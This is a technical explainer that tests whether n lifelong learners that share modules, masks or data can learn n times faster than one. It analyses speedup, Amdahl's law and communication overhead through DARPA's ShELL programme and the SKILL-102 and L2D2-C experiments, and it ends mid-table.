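# Whether n learners that share what they learn can learn n times faster than one

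## What it means to learn n times faster

A machine learner is a program that improves at a task by adjusting itself to data or its own experience. It usually works alone, but several learners can divide a set of tasks, or the data for one task, and share what each one learns. Ten learners gather experience ten times as quickly as one, so if each could make full use of what the other nine learned, the group might finish in a tenth of the time.

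Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2023) hypothesize in *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* that, if learning and sharing are efficient, "n agents may be up to n-times faster" than one agent at learning a given curriculum. An agent is a learner that works independently and can exchange knowledge with others, and a curriculum is the set of tasks it has to learn. In an appendix, they add that n agents that never communicate are each as slow as a single agent, so any speedup has to come from merging their knowledge. They also estimate that n agents need about n times the computation of one, plus whatever communication requires.

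### A defence programme for learners that share

The hypothesis comes from Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL), the programme that funded the paper. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced it on 28 June 2021. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others’ Experiences* reported that each project could receive up to $300,000 for a six-month feasibility study and up to $700,000 more for a year's work on a proof of concept. DARPA planned to send out large numbers of originally identical agents, which would meet different conditions, learn different lessons and then share them, according to the announcement in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ShELL program*. Sharing "could significantly reduce the amount of training required by any individual agent".

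That announcement contains no n-fold target. But *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Nath co-wrote, credits the DARPA call with two ways of comparing n agents with one. The first is how much better the n agents perform after a fixed time, and the second is how much sooner they reach a fixed level of performance. The hypothesis uses the second measure and predicts that n agents will reach that level in 1/n of the time one agent needs.

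ShELL had a slightly different purpose. DARPA's notice, as Nextgov quoted it, distinguished the programme from distributed learning that splits up tasks and data "solely for training efficiency". Each agent was to earn its reward on its own tasks. *Military researchers ask for artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (2021), in Military and Aerospace Electronics, drew the same contrast with groups of computers that divide up one job. A ShELL agent may never need the whole curriculum, whereas the hypothesis is about the time it takes to learn all of it. Nath and colleagues removed this difference by giving every agent random tasks from one common list.

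An ordinary machine-learning system trains once, on data that cover everything it will need, and then stops learning. A lifelong learner faces tasks one after another and keeps learning while in use. Its main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, and training on a new task changes connections that an old task depended on, so performance on the old task can collapse. Researchers counter this by replaying old examples, penalising changes to important connections, or reserving separate parameters for each task. Sharing adds to the problem, because knowledge from another learner can also overwrite old skills.

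In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions in an environment, such as a game or a simulated maze, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward. It is not given the right answers and has to produce its own data by acting. This is slow, and where rewards are sparse, a learner may take a long time to find the first one. That slowness is much of the reason for running many learners side by side.

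### Speedup, efficiency and four possible outcomes

Let T(n) be the time that n learners need to reach a fixed level of performance on the curriculum. The speedup is T(1) divided by T(n), and the efficiency is the speedup divided by n. If ten learners cut a 100-hour curriculum to 20 hours, their speedup is 5 and their efficiency is 0.5. Nath and colleagues write T(n) as LS(n) and call it "learning speed", a confusing name because it is a time and lower is better. They distinguish four outcomes.

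| Outcome | T(n) | Speedup | When it occurs, according to Nath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | about T(1) | about 1 | The agents do not communicate and nothing combines their knowledge |
| Less than n | between T(1)/n and T(1) | between 1 and n | The agents benefit from communication but lose some efficiency |
| About n | about T(1)/n | about n | The gain in speed makes up for the n-fold computation |
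| More than n | below T(1)/n | above n | The agents search in parallel for solutions to hard problems, for instance ones with sparse rewards |

The list leaves out the case where T(n) is greater than T(1), meaning the group is slower than a single learner. Communication can cause this, as the arithmetic below shows.

A speedup also depends on two choices that the ratio doesn't show: the target level of performance and the single learner used for comparison. If a lone learner gets stuck before reaching the target, T(1) has no value and the speedup can't be calculated. If the lone learner is a poor one, any group will look better by comparison. *Parallel Performance Analysis*, a course page from UVA Research Computing at the University of Virginia, computes speedup against the best method available to a single processor, and the same rule makes sense for learners.

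T(n) also depends on who has to reach the target. When a group divides its tasks, each member may be able to do only some of them. To handle this, Nath and colleagues tested an extra agent that does not learn but can fetch whatever the others know, so their T(n) is the time until the group's combined knowledge is good enough. The time until every member has mastered every task could be much longer.

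T(n) compares times, not scores. Suppose the group masters the curriculum in ten hours and a lone learner needs a hundred. At hour ten, the group's score may be ten times the lone learner's, and at hour one hundred the two scores are equal. The ratio of their scores has fallen from 10 to 1, but the speedup is still 10.

### Hours, samples and total work

"Faster" most naturally means taking less time. But when a learner must run physical trials to gather data, trials may be the scarce resource, and theorists may prefer to count them because the count does not depend on the hardware. *Service Placement in Small Cell Networks Using Distributed Best Arm Identification* (2025) uses this measure for a bandit problem, in which learners try options with uncertain payoffs to find the best one. It defines speedup as the number of samples that the best single-agent method needs, divided by the number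 that each of M cooperating agents needs. Agents that learn in isolation have a speedup of 1, and cooperating agents can reach at most M. The paper adds that the actual speedup can fall short of M because the random rewards influence when the agents communicate.

Speedup in samples per learner can differ from speedup in elapsed time. If ten learners each need a tenth of the samples that one learner would need alone, but spend half their time waiting for messages, their speedup is 10 in samples per learner and 5 in elapsed time.

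Neither count measures what the whole group consumes. Ten learners that finish in 10 hours have used 100 learner-hours, the same as one learner working for 100 hours. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College call this product of elapsed time and number of processors "effort", and include in it the time that processors stand idle. Ideally, effort stays the same as processors are added, but in practice it tends to rise. The group's effort equals T(1) divided by the efficiency, so the efficiency determines the size of the rise. At an efficiency of 0.5, ten learners still finish sooner than one but use twice as many learner-hours.

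So even if the hypothesis held perfectly, an n-fold speedup, in hours or in samples per learner, would normally deliver the result earlier without reducing total work. Total work falls only when the speedup exceeds n. For someone with a deadline, or with a hundred robots already in the field, an earlier result may be enough, but it is worth much less to someone paying for computation by the hour.

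### Dividing tasks and pooling samples

Learners can save time by dividing the curriculum. If there are ten unrelated tasks of ten hours each, ten learners can take one task apiece, share the results, and finish in ten hours instead of a hundred. This works best when the tasks are similar in length and there are at least as many tasks as learners. Nath and colleagues report gains in line with the number of agents when there are enough tasks. If one task accounts for 40 of the 100 hours and only one learner works on it, the learning takes at least 40 hours, so the speedup cannot exceed 2.5. The learners also need some coordination. If ten learners each choose one of the ten tasks at random, they cover only about six and a half different tasks on average, and the rest of their effort is duplicated.

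The other source of speedup is available even when there is only one task. Much of learning amounts to estimating something from noisy samples, and more samples give a better estimate. The average of N independent measurements has a typical error of σ/√N, where σ² is the variance of a single measurement. To bring the error down to e, a learner therefore needs about

N = σ²/e²

samples. The formula does not care who collects them. If n learners each collect σ²/(n·e²) and combine their averages, the error is the same, and each has done 1/n of the sampling. Suppose a learner wants to know how often a policy succeeds, the true rate is about one half, and it will accept a typical error of one percentage point. The variance is 0.25, so it needs 0.25/0.0001, or 2,500 attempts. Ten learners need 250 each, and every one of them has only to send its success count.

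All of this assumes that the learners are sampling the same thing. If a policy succeeds 40% of the time in one learner's environment and 60% in another's, the pooled estimate settles at 50%, and more samples only make both learners more confident in a figure that is wrong for each. Such differences between learners' data, environments or goals are called heterogeneity.

Pooling is harder when the learners are fitting a whole model and not a single average. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, analysed a simple recipe: spread N samples evenly over m machines, let each machine fit its own model, and average the fitted parameters. Under suitable conditions the mean-squared error shrinks in proportion to

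1/N + (m/N)²

The 1/N term is the error a single machine could achieve with all the data. The other term depends only on N/m, the number of samples on each machine, and is error that averaging does not remove. It stays the smaller of the two as long as m is below √N. Ignoring constants, a million samples can thus be split among as many as a thousand machines with no loss in the rate. With more machines than that, each has too little data for its own fit to be worth averaging. The same paper gives another method that also uses one round of communication but has an extra term of (m/N)³. By the same arithmetic, that method could use about ten thousand machines with no loss in the rate. The number of learners that can usefully pool their results therefore depends on how they combine them as well as on how many samples they have.

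### What the group cannot divide

Some of the work resists division. A group may have to train a common starting network before anyone can specialise, or one task may build on another, so that its learner has to wait. And sharing itself takes time. UVA Research Computing writes the time of any parallel computation as a sum of such parts, which for learners becomes

T(n) = serial part + (parallel part)/n + sharing overhead

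The serial part is the work that cannot be split, and the sharing overhead covers sending, receiving and integrating knowledge. With no overhead, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work is serial, the speedup is 1/(f + (1 − f)/n), which cannot exceed 1/f however large n is. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl argued that sequential housekeeping alone would limit the throughput of the computers of the day to five to seven times the sequential rate. Later writers turned his argument into the formula.

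Suppose a curriculum takes one learner 100 hours, of which 5 are serial, and sharing adds 0.1 hour per learner to the group's time. Ten learners then need 5 + 9.5 + 1 = 15.5 hours.

| Learners | T(n) in hours | Speedup | Efficiency | Total learner-hours | Speedup with no overhead (Amdahl) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.65 | 155 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 0.30 | 335 | 12.2 |
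| 100 | 16.0 | 6.3 | 0.06 | 1,595 | 16.8 |

Amdahl's law alone would allow a speedup of up to 20, but each new learner adds the same small amount of sharing time and saves less time than the one before. The best group size is the square root of 95/0.1, or about 31 learners, and a hundred learners are slightly slower than ten. A group of around 950 takes as long as one learner would, and any larger group is slower than one learner, a case missing from Nath and colleagues' list.

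How the overhead grows with the number of learners matters as much as its size. If the group could share everything in one hour regardless of its numbers, a hundred learners would need just under 7 hours, for a speedup of 14.4. This is one reason Soltoggio and colleagues expect that large groups may need hubs, nodes that gather and pass on knowledge for many others.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five language-model agents that divided coding jobs of twenty subtasks. As the law predicts, teams sped up most when eighteen of the subtasks were independent and hardly at all when sixteen depended on each other. Even on the highly parallel jobs, the speedups fell significantly short of the law's bound, although the shortfall was not significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models tested.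 The agents were doing work, not learning, so the experiment supports the law only as a description of divided labour.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. If instead the time is fixed and the work grows with the group, Gustafson's law gives a speedup of f + (1 − f)·n. With a serial fraction f of 5%, a hundred learners then do about 95 times as much as one learner in the same time, again if sharing adds no overhead. The hypothesis is about "a given curriculum", so it falls under Amdahl's law, which gives the smaller speedup. A lifelong learner that keeps meeting new tasks for years is arguably closer to Gustafson's case, and a group with a disappointing speedup on sixteen tasks might do much better on sixteen hundred.

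### What learners can pass to one another

The overhead of sharing depends heavily on what the learners send. Soltoggio and colleagues order the options roughly by how much computation a learner does before sharing, and find that the more it has already learned from its data, the less it has to send.

Raw data need the least preparation, and a learner of almost any design can use them. But images and other large records take up a lot of bandwidth and memory, and sending them gives up privacy. Gradients are the corrections to a model's parameters that a learner computes from its data. In federated learning, many devices send such updates to a central server and keep the data themselves. A whole model's parameters can hold what a learner extracted from a very large body of data, but the receiver generally needs a network of the same design to use them.

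Modules are smaller. All learners hold an identical fixed network, the backbone, and each task has its own small part built on top of it. One such part is a mask, which switches connections of the backbone on or off for one task. Nath and colleagues calculate that a mask with one bit per connection takes 1/32 of the space of a backbone stored at 32-bit precision. For large language models, adapters such as low-rank adaptation, which adjust a small set of parameters, could serve as modules. Learners can also exchange text, code or other symbols, which are compact but require a common language. Soltoggio and colleagues place the sharing of entire learning algorithms at the far end of the range.

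What the learners share affects where a speedup can come from. Sharing data or gradients suits learners that pool samples of one task. Gradients go out of date as the model changes, so the learners have to exchange them repeatedly. A module can be shared once, when it is finished, which suits learners that have divided the tasks among themselves.

When learners share also matters. Learners can broadcast what they know to everyone as soon as they know it, but a hundred learners that each broadcast one item send 9,900 messages, many of them redundant. On-demand sharing reduces this traffic by letting a learner ask only for what its current task requires. But it needs a way of labelling tasks so that other learners recognise the request, and a learner can miss useful knowledge because it never asked for it.

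## Image classifiers that each learn some tasks and exchange the results: SKILL-102

*Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes learners that divide 102 image-classification tasks and send each other the finished modules. In the setting it proposes, Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning (SKILL), identical agents work in different places with no central server. Each agent learns its own tasks one after another, without access to the data of earlier ones, and broadcasts what it learned to all the others. The goal is for every agent to be able to do every task.

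SKILL-102, the benchmark from Ge and colleagues, combines 102 published datasets with 5,033 classes and about two million training images, from flower species and aircraft models to chest X-rays and cartoon characters. An agent knows which task it is on during training, but in the test it has to assign each image to one of the 5,033 classes without being told the task. Ge and colleagues aimed for a speedup of at least 0.5N with N agents, which is an efficiency of 0.5.

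They report beating that goal by a wide margin. Hardesty (2023) writes in *AI That Teaches Other AI*, a University of Southern California article, that 102 agents with one task each cut the learning time by a factor of 101.5. The paper's own numbers give speedups from about 38 to nearly 102, depending on what one counts.

### A fixed network with small parts attached

The agents' frozen backbone is Xception, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. It turns a picture into 2,048 numbers, called features. For a new task with c classes, the agent trains only an output layer of 2,048 × c weights, which uses the features to score each class. For the average task, which has 49 classes, this layer takes up about 404 kilobytes. Because the backbone's weights never change, learning a new task cannot make an old output layer less accurate.

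Features learned from ordinary photos fit some tasks badly, so an agent can also learn "beneficial biases", one extra number per backbone neuron, which it adds to that neuron's output whenever it works on the task. These raised accuracy by 32 percentage points on dashcam images and by 25 on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, but by less than 4 points on average. Without them, the operation counts include running each training image through the backbone once. With them, the agent has to run every image forwards and backwards through the whole network in each of about 30 training passes, which takes about 90 times the computation.

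The last part is the task mapper, which predicts which task an image belongs to so that the agent can load the right output layer. Ge and colleagues built two versions. The first is a Gaussian mixture model classifier (GMMC). The agent that learned a task summarises its training features as 25 clusters and sends their centres and spreads, and a receiver assigns a new image to the task with the best-fitting cluster. The second version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average of each class, allowing for how features normally vary. The sender sends the class averages and five training images per class, and receivers estimate the variation from those images.

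### Checking the speedup

Ge and colleagues say they care about elapsed time, but they did not time a group of agents. They counted multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication and one addition, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic) and treated each byte an agent receives as 1,000 operations. This measures learning and communication in the same unit, and anyone with a slower network can use a higher number of operations per byte.

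The first two number columns below come from the paper. The recomputed efficiency is the computation an agent uses for learning divided by its total computation, including what it uses for receiving. The break-even column gives the number of operations per byte at which sharing takes as much computation as learning, making the efficiency one half.

| Variant | Learning per agent (operations) | Bytes received per agent | Efficiency, as printed | Efficiency, recomputed | Break-even price per byte | Accuracy |
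|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMMC | 1.69 × 10¹⁴ | 82 million | 0.999995 | 0.9995 | about 2 million | 67.4% |
| GMMC with biases | 1.53 × 10¹⁶ | 103 million | 0.9999999 | 0.99999 | about 150 million | 70.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 1.69 × 10¹⁴ | 6.72 billion | 0.997 | 0.96 | about 25,000 | 68.9% |
| Mahalanobis with biases | 1.53 × 10¹⁶ | 6.74 billion | 0.99996 | 0.9996 | about 2.3 million | 72.1% |

The caption of the original table describes 51 agents with two tasks each, but the numbers fit 102 agents with one task each. A lone agent without biases needs 1.73 × 10¹⁶ operations to learn the whole curriculum, and the table lists 1/102 of that for each member of the group. The number of bytes received also matches the modules for 101 other tasks. For GMMC, the printed efficiency compares one agent's communication with the computation for the whole curriculum instead of that agent's own share.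 This makes the overhead look about a hundred times smaller than it is, though the corrected efficiency is still 0.9995.

The problem is larger for the Mahalanobis variant, whose columns give an efficiency of 0.96 (a speedup of about 98) rather than the printed 0.997. The text gives the data sent per task as 0.8 megabytes (GMMC) to 1.8 megabytes (Mahalanobis with biases), but the Mahalanobis byte counts work out to about 67 megabytes per task. The 1.8-megabyte figure counts five images per task, whereas the method sends five per class.

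The accounting seems to leave out the computation needed to run raw images through the backbone, which a receiver must do before it can use them. For about 25,000 images at 8.44 billion operations each, this takes 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, more than the agent used to learn its own task. Including them lowers the efficiency of the Mahalanobis variant without biases to about 0.44, below the goal of 0.5. Since all agents have the same backbone, the sender could pass on the features it has already computed, at about 8 kilobytes per image instead of 268. This would nearly eliminate both the traffic and the extra computation.

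The appropriate number of operations to count per byte depends on the ratio of processor speed to network speed. For a graphics card that performs 10 trillion operations a second, 1,000 operations per byte implies a connection of 80 gigabits a second. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, the card could perform 80,000 operations in the time it takes to send a byte. An average task without biases would then take about 17 seconds to learn. Receiving the other 101 modules would take less than a second with GMMC, for an efficiency of 0.96, but 54 seconds with Mahalanobis, for an efficiency of 0.24. Agents on small devices could tolerate much slower networks, because their slower processors would take longer to learn each task.

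The variants with biases appear to speed up almost perfectly at any plausible weight for communication, but only because they take so much computation to train that the overhead is small by comparison. With biases, each of 102 agents needs 1.53 × 10¹⁶ operations, almost as many as one agent needs to learn all 102 tasks without biases. Training biases adds about three points of accuracy but cancels nearly all the speedup from working in parallel.

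### Waiting for the largest task

The calculation assigns every agent the computation needed for an average task, but the tasks in SKILL-102 range from 112 training images (a set of cartoon characters from *Dragon Ball*) to 54,035 (a food dataset), with a mean of about 20,000. Since computation grows with the number of images, the food dataset limits 102 agents with one task each to a speedup of 2,041,225/54,035, or about 38, and an efficiency of 0.37.

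Measured by elapsed time, 102 agents miss the goal Ge and colleagues set, but fewer agents would meet it. If 51 agents each took one large and one small task, they could finish almost as soon as 102, with an efficiency of about 0.7. Around 38 agents could reach an efficiency close to 1 if they divided the work evenly. Adding more agents than that only increases the time spent waiting.

Even this result depends on trimming the data. Ge and colleagues capped each dataset at roughly 54,000 training images, mainly so that some of the methods they compared against could finish in reasonable time. The full datasets hold 4.1 million training images, 549,151 of them in one insect dataset. With one agent per task, training on the full datasets would be at most 7.5 times faster. Agents could split the largest tasks, but that would require pooling samples of one task, which SKILL does not attempt.

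### Why sharing is cheap, and where it stops paying

The high efficiencies come from three conditions. No task needs the result of another, so no agent has to wait before it starts. The modules are tiny compared with the backbone, which would take about 92 megabytes to send. A receiver with the GMMC mapper does no training and only stores the new output layer and clusters with those it already has. Ge and colleagues argue that most of the single-agent methods they tested cannot work this way. With elastic weight consolidation, for instance, which penalises changes to important connections, a second agent would have to wait for the first agent's full network before starting.

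Ge and colleagues could parallelise only one of the eight methods they compared, SupSup, which learns a mask for each task over a fixed random network. Each mask takes up 3 megabytes, so sharing them also requires little communication, but SupSup reached only 56.2% accuracy even though Ge and colleagues gave it the task each image came from. The other seven scored between 8% and 35% with a single agent. All the lightweight learners did better, and their accuracy does not depend on N, because one agent ends up with the same modules as 102. The speedup ratio therefore compares one agent and N agents at the same level of performance.

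Adding agents hardly changes how much each one has to receive either. An agent needs every module it did not train itself, so the amount depends mainly on the number of tasks. This scales better than an overhead that grows with each extra learner, but a longer curriculum gives every agent more to receive. With one agent per task, GMMC modules and each byte counted as 1,000 operations, receiving would take as much work as learning at about 200,000 tasks. Laurent Itti, who led the project, told Hardesty that the approach could scale to "thousands or millions of tasks". At a million tasks, the efficiency would be about 0.17.

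The mapper would fail long before that. If it always picked the right task, the learners would be 77.9% accurate without biases and 81.6% with them. After 102 tasks, it picks the right one for 84.9% of images with GMMC and 87.1% with Mahalanobis. Some errors are easy to understand, such as GMMC assigning 11 of the 18 *Dragon Ball* test images to a dataset from another cartoon, *One Piece*. Ge and colleagues fitted a line to the mapper's accuracy as the number of tasks grew and concluded that 500 tasks were realistic. Their line for GMMC, accuracy = 0.952 − 0.0012 × tasks, gives 35% at 500. That is far better than guessing, but the mapper would still load the wrong output layer for about two images in three. Communications of the ACM's *Lifelong Learning at the Edge* also names the mapper as the biggest obstacle to going beyond 500 tasks.

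Agents might save time by learning from each other's modules, and Ge and colleagues tested this. When a new task combined classes from two earlier ones, an output layer that started from the old weights reached its best accuracy in one or two training passes, while one that started from random weights needed up to 30. But by their accounting, training the output layer is only about 0.14% of the work of learning a task without biases, and nearly all the rest is running images through the backbone, so fewer passes would barely shorten T(n). Starting from old weights helps more when images are scarce. With five images per class on one food dataset, it raised accuracy from 35% to 46%. But agents that all start together have no earlier modules to borrow, so they would have to do less in parallel to get this help.

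### The cost of the shared backbone

None of these figures include the training of the backbone. *Xception* (2016), which introduced the network, reports that training a model on ImageNet took 60 graphics processors about three days. At the rates Ge and colleagues give, one training pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million images takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, nearly twice what a lone agent needs for all 102 tasks without biases, and pretraining takes many passes. If the group had to wait for just one such pass on a single machine, Amdahl's law predicts that the speedup would fall from 102 to about 1.5.

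Leaving out the backbone's training is reasonable because the backbone already existed, the lone agent needs it too, and any number of groups can reuse it. But the near-perfect speedup then applies only to adding tasks to a finished vision system, and most of the learning happened earlier, in one place.

In *Distributed Continual Learning*, Le, Hussing and Eaton (2024) object that methods like this one require every agent to have the same network, and that such work usually compares itself only with a lone agent and ignores the hidden overhead of communication. The first objection holds, because the agents all depend on the same backbone. The last is too harsh on Ge and colleagues, who do account for each byte sent, although they don't limit how many bytes an agent can send. When Le and colleagues limited communication in their own experiments, sharing modules gave the best performance for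 the least traffic, ahead of sharing data or whole models. That supports the choice of modules, but Le and colleagues measured how well the agents performed and did not measure how much sooner they finished.

### The same design in language models

Developers of large language models have a similar reason to divide the work, because retraining a model from scratch for each new skill is expensive. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) gave seven simulated data owners a frozen public model. Without seeing the others' data, each owner trained an expert, a block of parameters that works alongside the public model's own. A router then decides which experts process each piece of text. It initially represents each expert by an average over documents from that expert's data, so it does much the same job as the SKILL mapper. The combined model improved on the public one by an average of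 41% across 31 tasks. It also beat a standard mixture of experts trained with the same amount of computation and no restrictions on data, so in this case learning in isolation required no extra computation in total.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to later stages of training, where keeping the shared part frozen worked less well. The paper trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no tool training. When it could also adjust the layers that read and produce words, it scored 46.4. The experts' shared layers therefore drifted apart, and combining the experts now required averaging those layers and training a router on a small sample of everyone's data.

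The merged model scored 49.1 overall, against 50.5 for retraining on everything and 47.8 for retraining without the compute-heavy stage of extra pretraining on new material. Adding a domain takes the same amount of compute however many the model already has, whereas retraining has to process them all again. However, the model grows with every expert, and switching to a better starting model would mean retraining all the experts. Likewise, a new backbone in SKILL would make all 102 output layers useless.

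Small adapters are closer in size to SKILL's modules. *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes a frozen language model on which different teams can combine their adapters, but gives no comparison with a single adapter trained on the same budget. Choosing among adapters is again the hard part. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) describes this problem for queries that have no task label and may fit none of the available adapters. A single job can also need more than one adapter. In tests reported in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026), a model with two fused adapters or one fixed adapter failed multi-step tasks outright. The model solved 116 tasks in total when it could switch adapters as it worked, and 59 when it delegated to subagents. An image in SKILL-102 needs only one output layer, so the mapper has to choose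 correctly only once per image.

Separate learners may also be training more modules than they need. Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, found that adapters for different tasks overlap so much that a learner can use 20–70% fewer of them and perform as well or better. Groups could reduce their traffic by the same amount, but a learner can reuse only adapters it already has, and learners working at the same time do not have each other's. Researchers are also trying to make adapters less dependent on one backbone. *GRAFT* (2026) tests whether an adapter trained on one model can serve as the starting point for training on another. The receiver then has to do some learning of its own, which SKILL's agents avoid.

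## Reinforcement learners that request each other's policies: L2D2-C

Ge and colleagues calculated their speedup from operation counts. Nath and colleagues, who proposed the n-fold hypothesis, instead measured how soon groups of agents and a single agent reached a given score. Their system, L2D2-C (lifelong learning distributed decentralized collective), uses reinforcement learners that solve small navigation tasks. The agents draw their tasks at random, may get the same task again later, and receive a module only when they ask for one.

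The paper reports that L2D2-C speeds up learning "by a factor close to the number of agents". The measurements support this for some group sizes and target scores, but not for a curriculum with only three tasks.

### A random network and a mask for each task

SKILL needed a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, while L2D2-C uses one with random weights that are never trained. Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues had shown in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) that a single agent can learn a series of tasks with such a network by learning which connections to use.

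Each connection has a fixed weight and, for every task, a score. If the score is above zero, the connection is on for that task, and otherwise it is off. A layer with weights W and mask M turns its input x into

(W ⊙ M) · x

where M contains a 1 for every connection that is on and a 0 for every other, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. During training the agent changes only the scores. A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no hint about which way to move a score, so the training method ignores the switch when it works out the corrections and treats the score as if it had passed straight through. In effect, the agent searches a random network for a smaller network that happens to be a good policy.

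As with SKILL's frozen backbone, new tasks cannot damage old ones. The price is storage, since the agent keeps one mask per task. It can also start a new task from a weighted mix of the scores it already has:

S(mix) = β₁S₁ + … + βₖSₖ + βₖ₊₁Sₖ₊₁

Here S₁ to Sₖ are the scores for earlier tasks, Sₖ₊₁ is a new set of scores for the new task, and the agent learns the weights β as it trains. If an old task resembles the new one, its β grows. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues found that mixing scores this way sped up learning and let an agent solve some tasks whose rewards were too rare for it to learn from scratch.

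A random backbone needs no pretraining, which is the largest hidden overhead in SKILL, and agents can build identical copies from the same random seed. But the modules are larger than SKILL's, because a mask has an entry for every connection in the backbone, whereas a SKILL output layer is a small fraction of the size of its backbone. L2D2-C also sends the scores rather than the compact one-bit masks, because a receiver that got only the bits would have to set up new scores before it could continue training. If the scores have the same precision as the weights, each transfer is as large as the whole backbone.

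### How an agent asks for a mask

An agent contacts the others when it starts a task, and again whenever it has trained alone for a set period. The exchange has four steps:

1. Query: the agent sends every other agent that is online the label of its task and its own recent score on it.
2. Query response: an agent that has met the task before, and scores at least 10% better on it, replies with its score. The rest do not answer.
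3. Mask request: the first agent picks the highest score among the replies and asks that one agent for its mask.
4. Mask transfer: the chosen agent sends the mask, and the first agent continues training from there.

The 10% rule stops agents from sending masks that would bring almost no improvement, and it reduces transfers as the group gets better. The pseudocode accepts a peer only if 0.9 times the peer's score exceeds the agent's own. On a task with a maximum score of 1, an agent that already scores 0.9 therefore cannot get another mask, though it keeps sending queries. *Distributed Multi-Agent Lifelong Learning* describes a related framework, PEEPLL, in which agents also ask peers for help and communicate less as they learn more.

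If each of n agents sends queries at a rate f, the number of queries grows with f·n², while the number of transfers grows only with f·n. When all agents query each other once, 12 agents send 132 queries and transfer at most 12 masks, while 120 agents send 14,280 queries and transfer at most 120 masks. A query contains little more than a label, a score and a return address, so the quadratic growth matters little for small groups.

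The agents exchange policies without a central computer. Each agent keeps a list of other agents' addresses, and a newcomer gets the list from the first agent it contacts, so agents can join and leave at any time.

An agent in L2D2-C takes the best mask on offer and does not average the work of other agents on the same task. If two agents train on one task at the same time, the group therefore gets the better of two attempts, but does not finish in half the time, as two learners that pool samples might. If they train one after the other, the second continues from the first's progress. So most of L2D2-C's speedup has to come from dividing the curriculum among agents.

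### Sixteen mazes, three mazes and an agent that only watches

The larger curriculum has 16 tasks from the CT-graph, a family of tree-shaped mazes in which every position is a small greyscale image. At some positions the agent has to wait, and at others it has to choose a branch. The wrong kind of action ends the attempt, and only one end point gives a reward. Two tasks can share images but have the reward in different places, so a policy that solves one fails on the other.

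Nath and colleagues put the chance that a random agent finds the reward in a three-level tree at 1 in 2,187. The same calculation gives 1 in 243 for the two-level trees in this experiment. A beginner's attempts are short, so an agent gets thousands of them before it changes task. Although the reward is sparse, even a lone agent should find it a few dozen times by luck.

The smaller curriculum has three Minigrid tasks, in which an agent that sees only part of a grid must find its way past walls to a goal.

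Each agent drew a random task, trained on it for a fixed number of steps (a learning slot) and then drew again, whether or not it had mastered the task. An agent had 64 slots of 12,800 steps in the CT-graph and 12 slots of 102,400 steps in Minigrid. Nath and colleagues ran 1, 4 and 12 agents on each curriculum and repeated every run with five random seeds. The single agent ran the same algorithm as the groups, L2D2-C with n = 1.

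To score a group without interrupting it, they used the extra agent that fetches what the others know but does not learn. This evaluating agent does not answer queries either, and it goes through all the tasks over and over, testing the best policies it can get. They compared its results for a group and for the lone agent in two ways:

- The performance advantage is the group's total score divided by the lone agent's score at the same moment.
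- The time advantage is the time the lone agent needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the group needs. This is the speedup T(1)/T(n), with the target score stated.

On the 16 CT-graph tasks, the performance advantage peaked early at about n and then shrank as the single agent caught up. The time advantage mostly exceeded n for target scores above roughly 30% of the maximum. It was smaller for lower targets because the agents do not pool samples, so twelve agents learn their first task no sooner than one does. The time advantage therefore starts near 1 and grows as the group finishes other tasks in parallel.

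On the three Minigrid tasks, the time advantage did not exceed n. However, the lone agent and the group of four sometimes got stuck with mediocre policies, while the group of 12 did not, presumably because at least one of its many parallel attempts would succeed.

Nath and colleagues measure time in these results by the number of checkpoints the evaluating agent has completed. They treat this as elapsed time because, they write, that agent runs at a constant speed. But in their later test with dropped connections, an evaluator that monitored all 12 agents completed 154 checkpoints over what appears to be the same period in which one that monitored a single agent completed 192. Checkpoints thus seem to take about 25% longer with 12 agents to query. If that was also true in the main experiment, a time advantage of 12 in checkpoints would be about 9.6 in hours. Twelve learners on one server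 may also slow each other and the evaluator down. The paper does not give the length of a checkpoint in seconds.

### Speedups from 2 to 32 agents

Nath and colleagues also ran groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 agents on the same number of CT-graph tasks, and four agents on 16 tasks. They ran each of these only once. They report how long each group and a lone agent took to reach 20%, 50% and 70% of the maximum score, as a percentage of a "total time", the time to reach 95%. This has to be the lone agent's time, since the group of 32 was already at 96.8% after a fifth of it. Dividing the lone agent's time by the group's gives these speedups:

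| Agents | Tasks | Speedup at 20% | Speedup at 50% | Speedup at 70% | Efficiency at 50% | Efficiency at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.92 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 16 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
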